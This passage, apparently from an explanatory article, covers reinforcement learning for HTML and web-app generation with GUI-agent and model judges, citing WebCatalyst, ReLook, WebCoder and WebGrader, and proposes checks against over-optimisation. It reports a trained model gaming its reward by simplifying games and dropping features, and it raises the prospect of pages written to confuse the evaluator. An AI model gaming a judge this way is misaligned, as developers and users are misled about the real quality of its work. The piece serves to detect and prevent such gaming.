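| Plus keeping the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

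The GUI agent raised accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly lowered the appearance score, probably because some functional fixes damaged the layout. Keeping earlier versions let the system undo that damage.

Lu and colleagues also used the sum of the two scores as a reward for each round. Training with this reward raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from example sessions, from 38.9% to 45.4% and its appearance score from 3.4 to 3.7. With only one of the scores as the reward, accuracy reached just over 40%.

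The same vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, supplied the feedback and ran the benchmark's functional tests, so the trained model may partly have learned that model's biases. Reassuringly, replacing the feedback model with GPT-4o during revision left accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.1%, although Qwen2.5-VL-32B still ran the tests. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat this check for training. Training also made the sites longer, which they interpret as useful complexity. Given the Qwen Team's results, that interpretation needs a separate test.

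The WebCatalyst experiments in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* show that a page's appearance can suffer when training does too little to preserve it. The researchers trained a Qwen model mainly on requests for games, while a GUI agent operated each page and a model judged the session.

| Reward | *WebGen-Bench* accuracy | Game function | Game appearance |
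|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Agent-based score | 52.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| With a penalty for looking worse than GPT-5.5's page | 56.8 | 58.2 | 82.3 |
| With extra credit for code that ran successfully | 56.9 | 63.2 | 87.5 |

When trained on the agent-based score alone, the model learned to simplify its games and leave features out. The few remaining interactions were easy to verify, and the judge gave too little weight to the missing features. The model's *WebGen-Bench* score still improved steadily, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

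To set the penalty, the system compares the best screenshot of the new page with that of a reference page. If the new page is clearly worse in layout, visual hierarchy or completeness, the system subtracts points from its reward, but it adds none if the page looks better. Using the model's own earlier pages as references also restored appearance at first, but several scores fell later in training. Using GPT-5.5's pages gave steadier results.

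The extra credit in the last row depends on which code ran. When an action succeeds, the system records the functions that handled it and gives their code a larger share of the credit. With this method, training reached a similar reward in a little over half as many steps.

### Does a page that suits an agent suit people?

*Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (November 2025) makes the agent's success the explicit goal of a redesign. A coding model writes an application, receives feedback on which tasks the page can't support and where an agent got stuck, and revises the page. The paper covers 52 applications with 30 tasks each.

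With GPT-5 as the coding model, the share of tasks the pages supported rose from 67.9% to 81.5%. The share that the agent UI-TARS completed rose only from 24.5% to 26.0%. Weaker coding models gained more. UI-TARS's success rate on Qwen3-Coder's pages rose from 7.3% to 19.0%. According to the paper, agents did better with plainer styling, stronger contrast and simpler layouts.

The agents arrived at these preferences with help from the revision instructions, which called for a simple colour scheme, no decorative animation and controls that fit in one window, and put testability ahead of "human aesthetics". The study didn't measure whether people liked the new pages. Its results show that the changes together can help an agent, but their effect on people has to be argued case by case.

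| Change | How it can help people | How it can harm them |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger contrast and clear button edges | Controls are easier to see | The page may lose a requested soft or hand-drawn style |
| Buttons beside a slider | People who find dragging difficult can use it | The page has more controls |
| Less scrolling | People are less likely to miss a control | The screen may become crowded |
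| No decorative animation | There is less to distract the user | A game or light show may become dull |
| Less strict validation | Forms accept unusual names and phone formats | Forms may accept impossible entries |
| Fewer confirmation steps | Repeated tasks take less time | Mistakes are harder to catch |

The overlap is strongest for basic obstacles. If neither an agent nor a person can find "Confirm", a clearer label helps both. One revision in the study added a "Running" indicator to a light-show controller, which would be useful to anyone.

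The conflict is clearest in validation. A coding model instructed not to block input could remove the date check from page A. That would give page A one of page B's faults, yet an agent asked only to complete bookings would succeed more often. Taste is another limit, because designers disagree about density and decoration, and adopting a single agent-friendly style would settle those disagreements without consulting anyone. An agent's difficulty is therefore a good reason to inspect a control, but it should not replace a vote on the page.

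### Checks for over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the judge's score but no longer improves the pages, or makes them worse. Developers can design the reward to close some of the predictable loopholes. *ReLook* (2025) gives no visual reward to a page without a valid screenshot, and applies a length penalty that starts at 12,000 tokens and reaches its maximum at 14,000. *WebCoder* (2026) gives no reward to a project that fails to build, open or render. It scores the others with programmed checks and a model judge weighted at 0.4, so a project can't get full marks from the judge's score alone.

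*WebGrader* (2026) counts a missing feature as a failure, which removes the incentive to leave out difficult features. It excludes a result only when the evaluator is at fault, which happened in 3.1% of 12,124 verdicts during training. Developers should monitor that share, because a model could learn to write pages that confuse the evaluator.

WebGrader's checks stay fixed throughout training, whereas the Qwen Team argues that a judge must keep improving along with the model it trains. Fixed checks make scores comparable over time but give the model longer to find their weaknesses. A workable compromise is to revise the training judge between runs and keep a separate final evaluation that is never used as a reward.

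The most direct final evaluation is a new round of human votes on the trained model's pages, because votes on older pages can't reveal a trick that the model learned later. Voters should compare pages from before and after training without knowing which is which, and a page that doesn't build should count as a loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56.7%, a developer would need about 430 votes, not counting ties. At 230 seconds per vote, as in Chi and colleagues' dataset, that would take about 27 hours.

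A different agent can run more often and at lower cost. WebCatalyst used GPT-5.6 Terra during training, while the game benchmark in its evaluation used UI-TARS. Its gains are therefore more convincing than those of a system trained and tested with the same model. A model from another developer is a better choice than a larger one from the same family. If the score rises with the training agent but stays flat with the other, the model has probably adapted to the training agent's behavior.

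Hidden tasks test whether the model has learned more than the judge's checklist. For booking pages, the reward might cover choosing a time and pressing "Confirm", while the hidden tasks cover choosing a past date, pressing "Back" and reloading the page. Some hidden tasks should measure qualities that the reward omits altogether. More functional tests, for example, would not have exposed the decline in the appearance of WebCatalyst's games.

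These checks are most useful when run at several points during training. If the reward keeps rising while results on the hidden tasks or in the votes get worse, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model. Reading the traces of the highest-scoring pages may reveal how the model is exploiting the judge, since a flaw in the judge raises the reward most on those pages.
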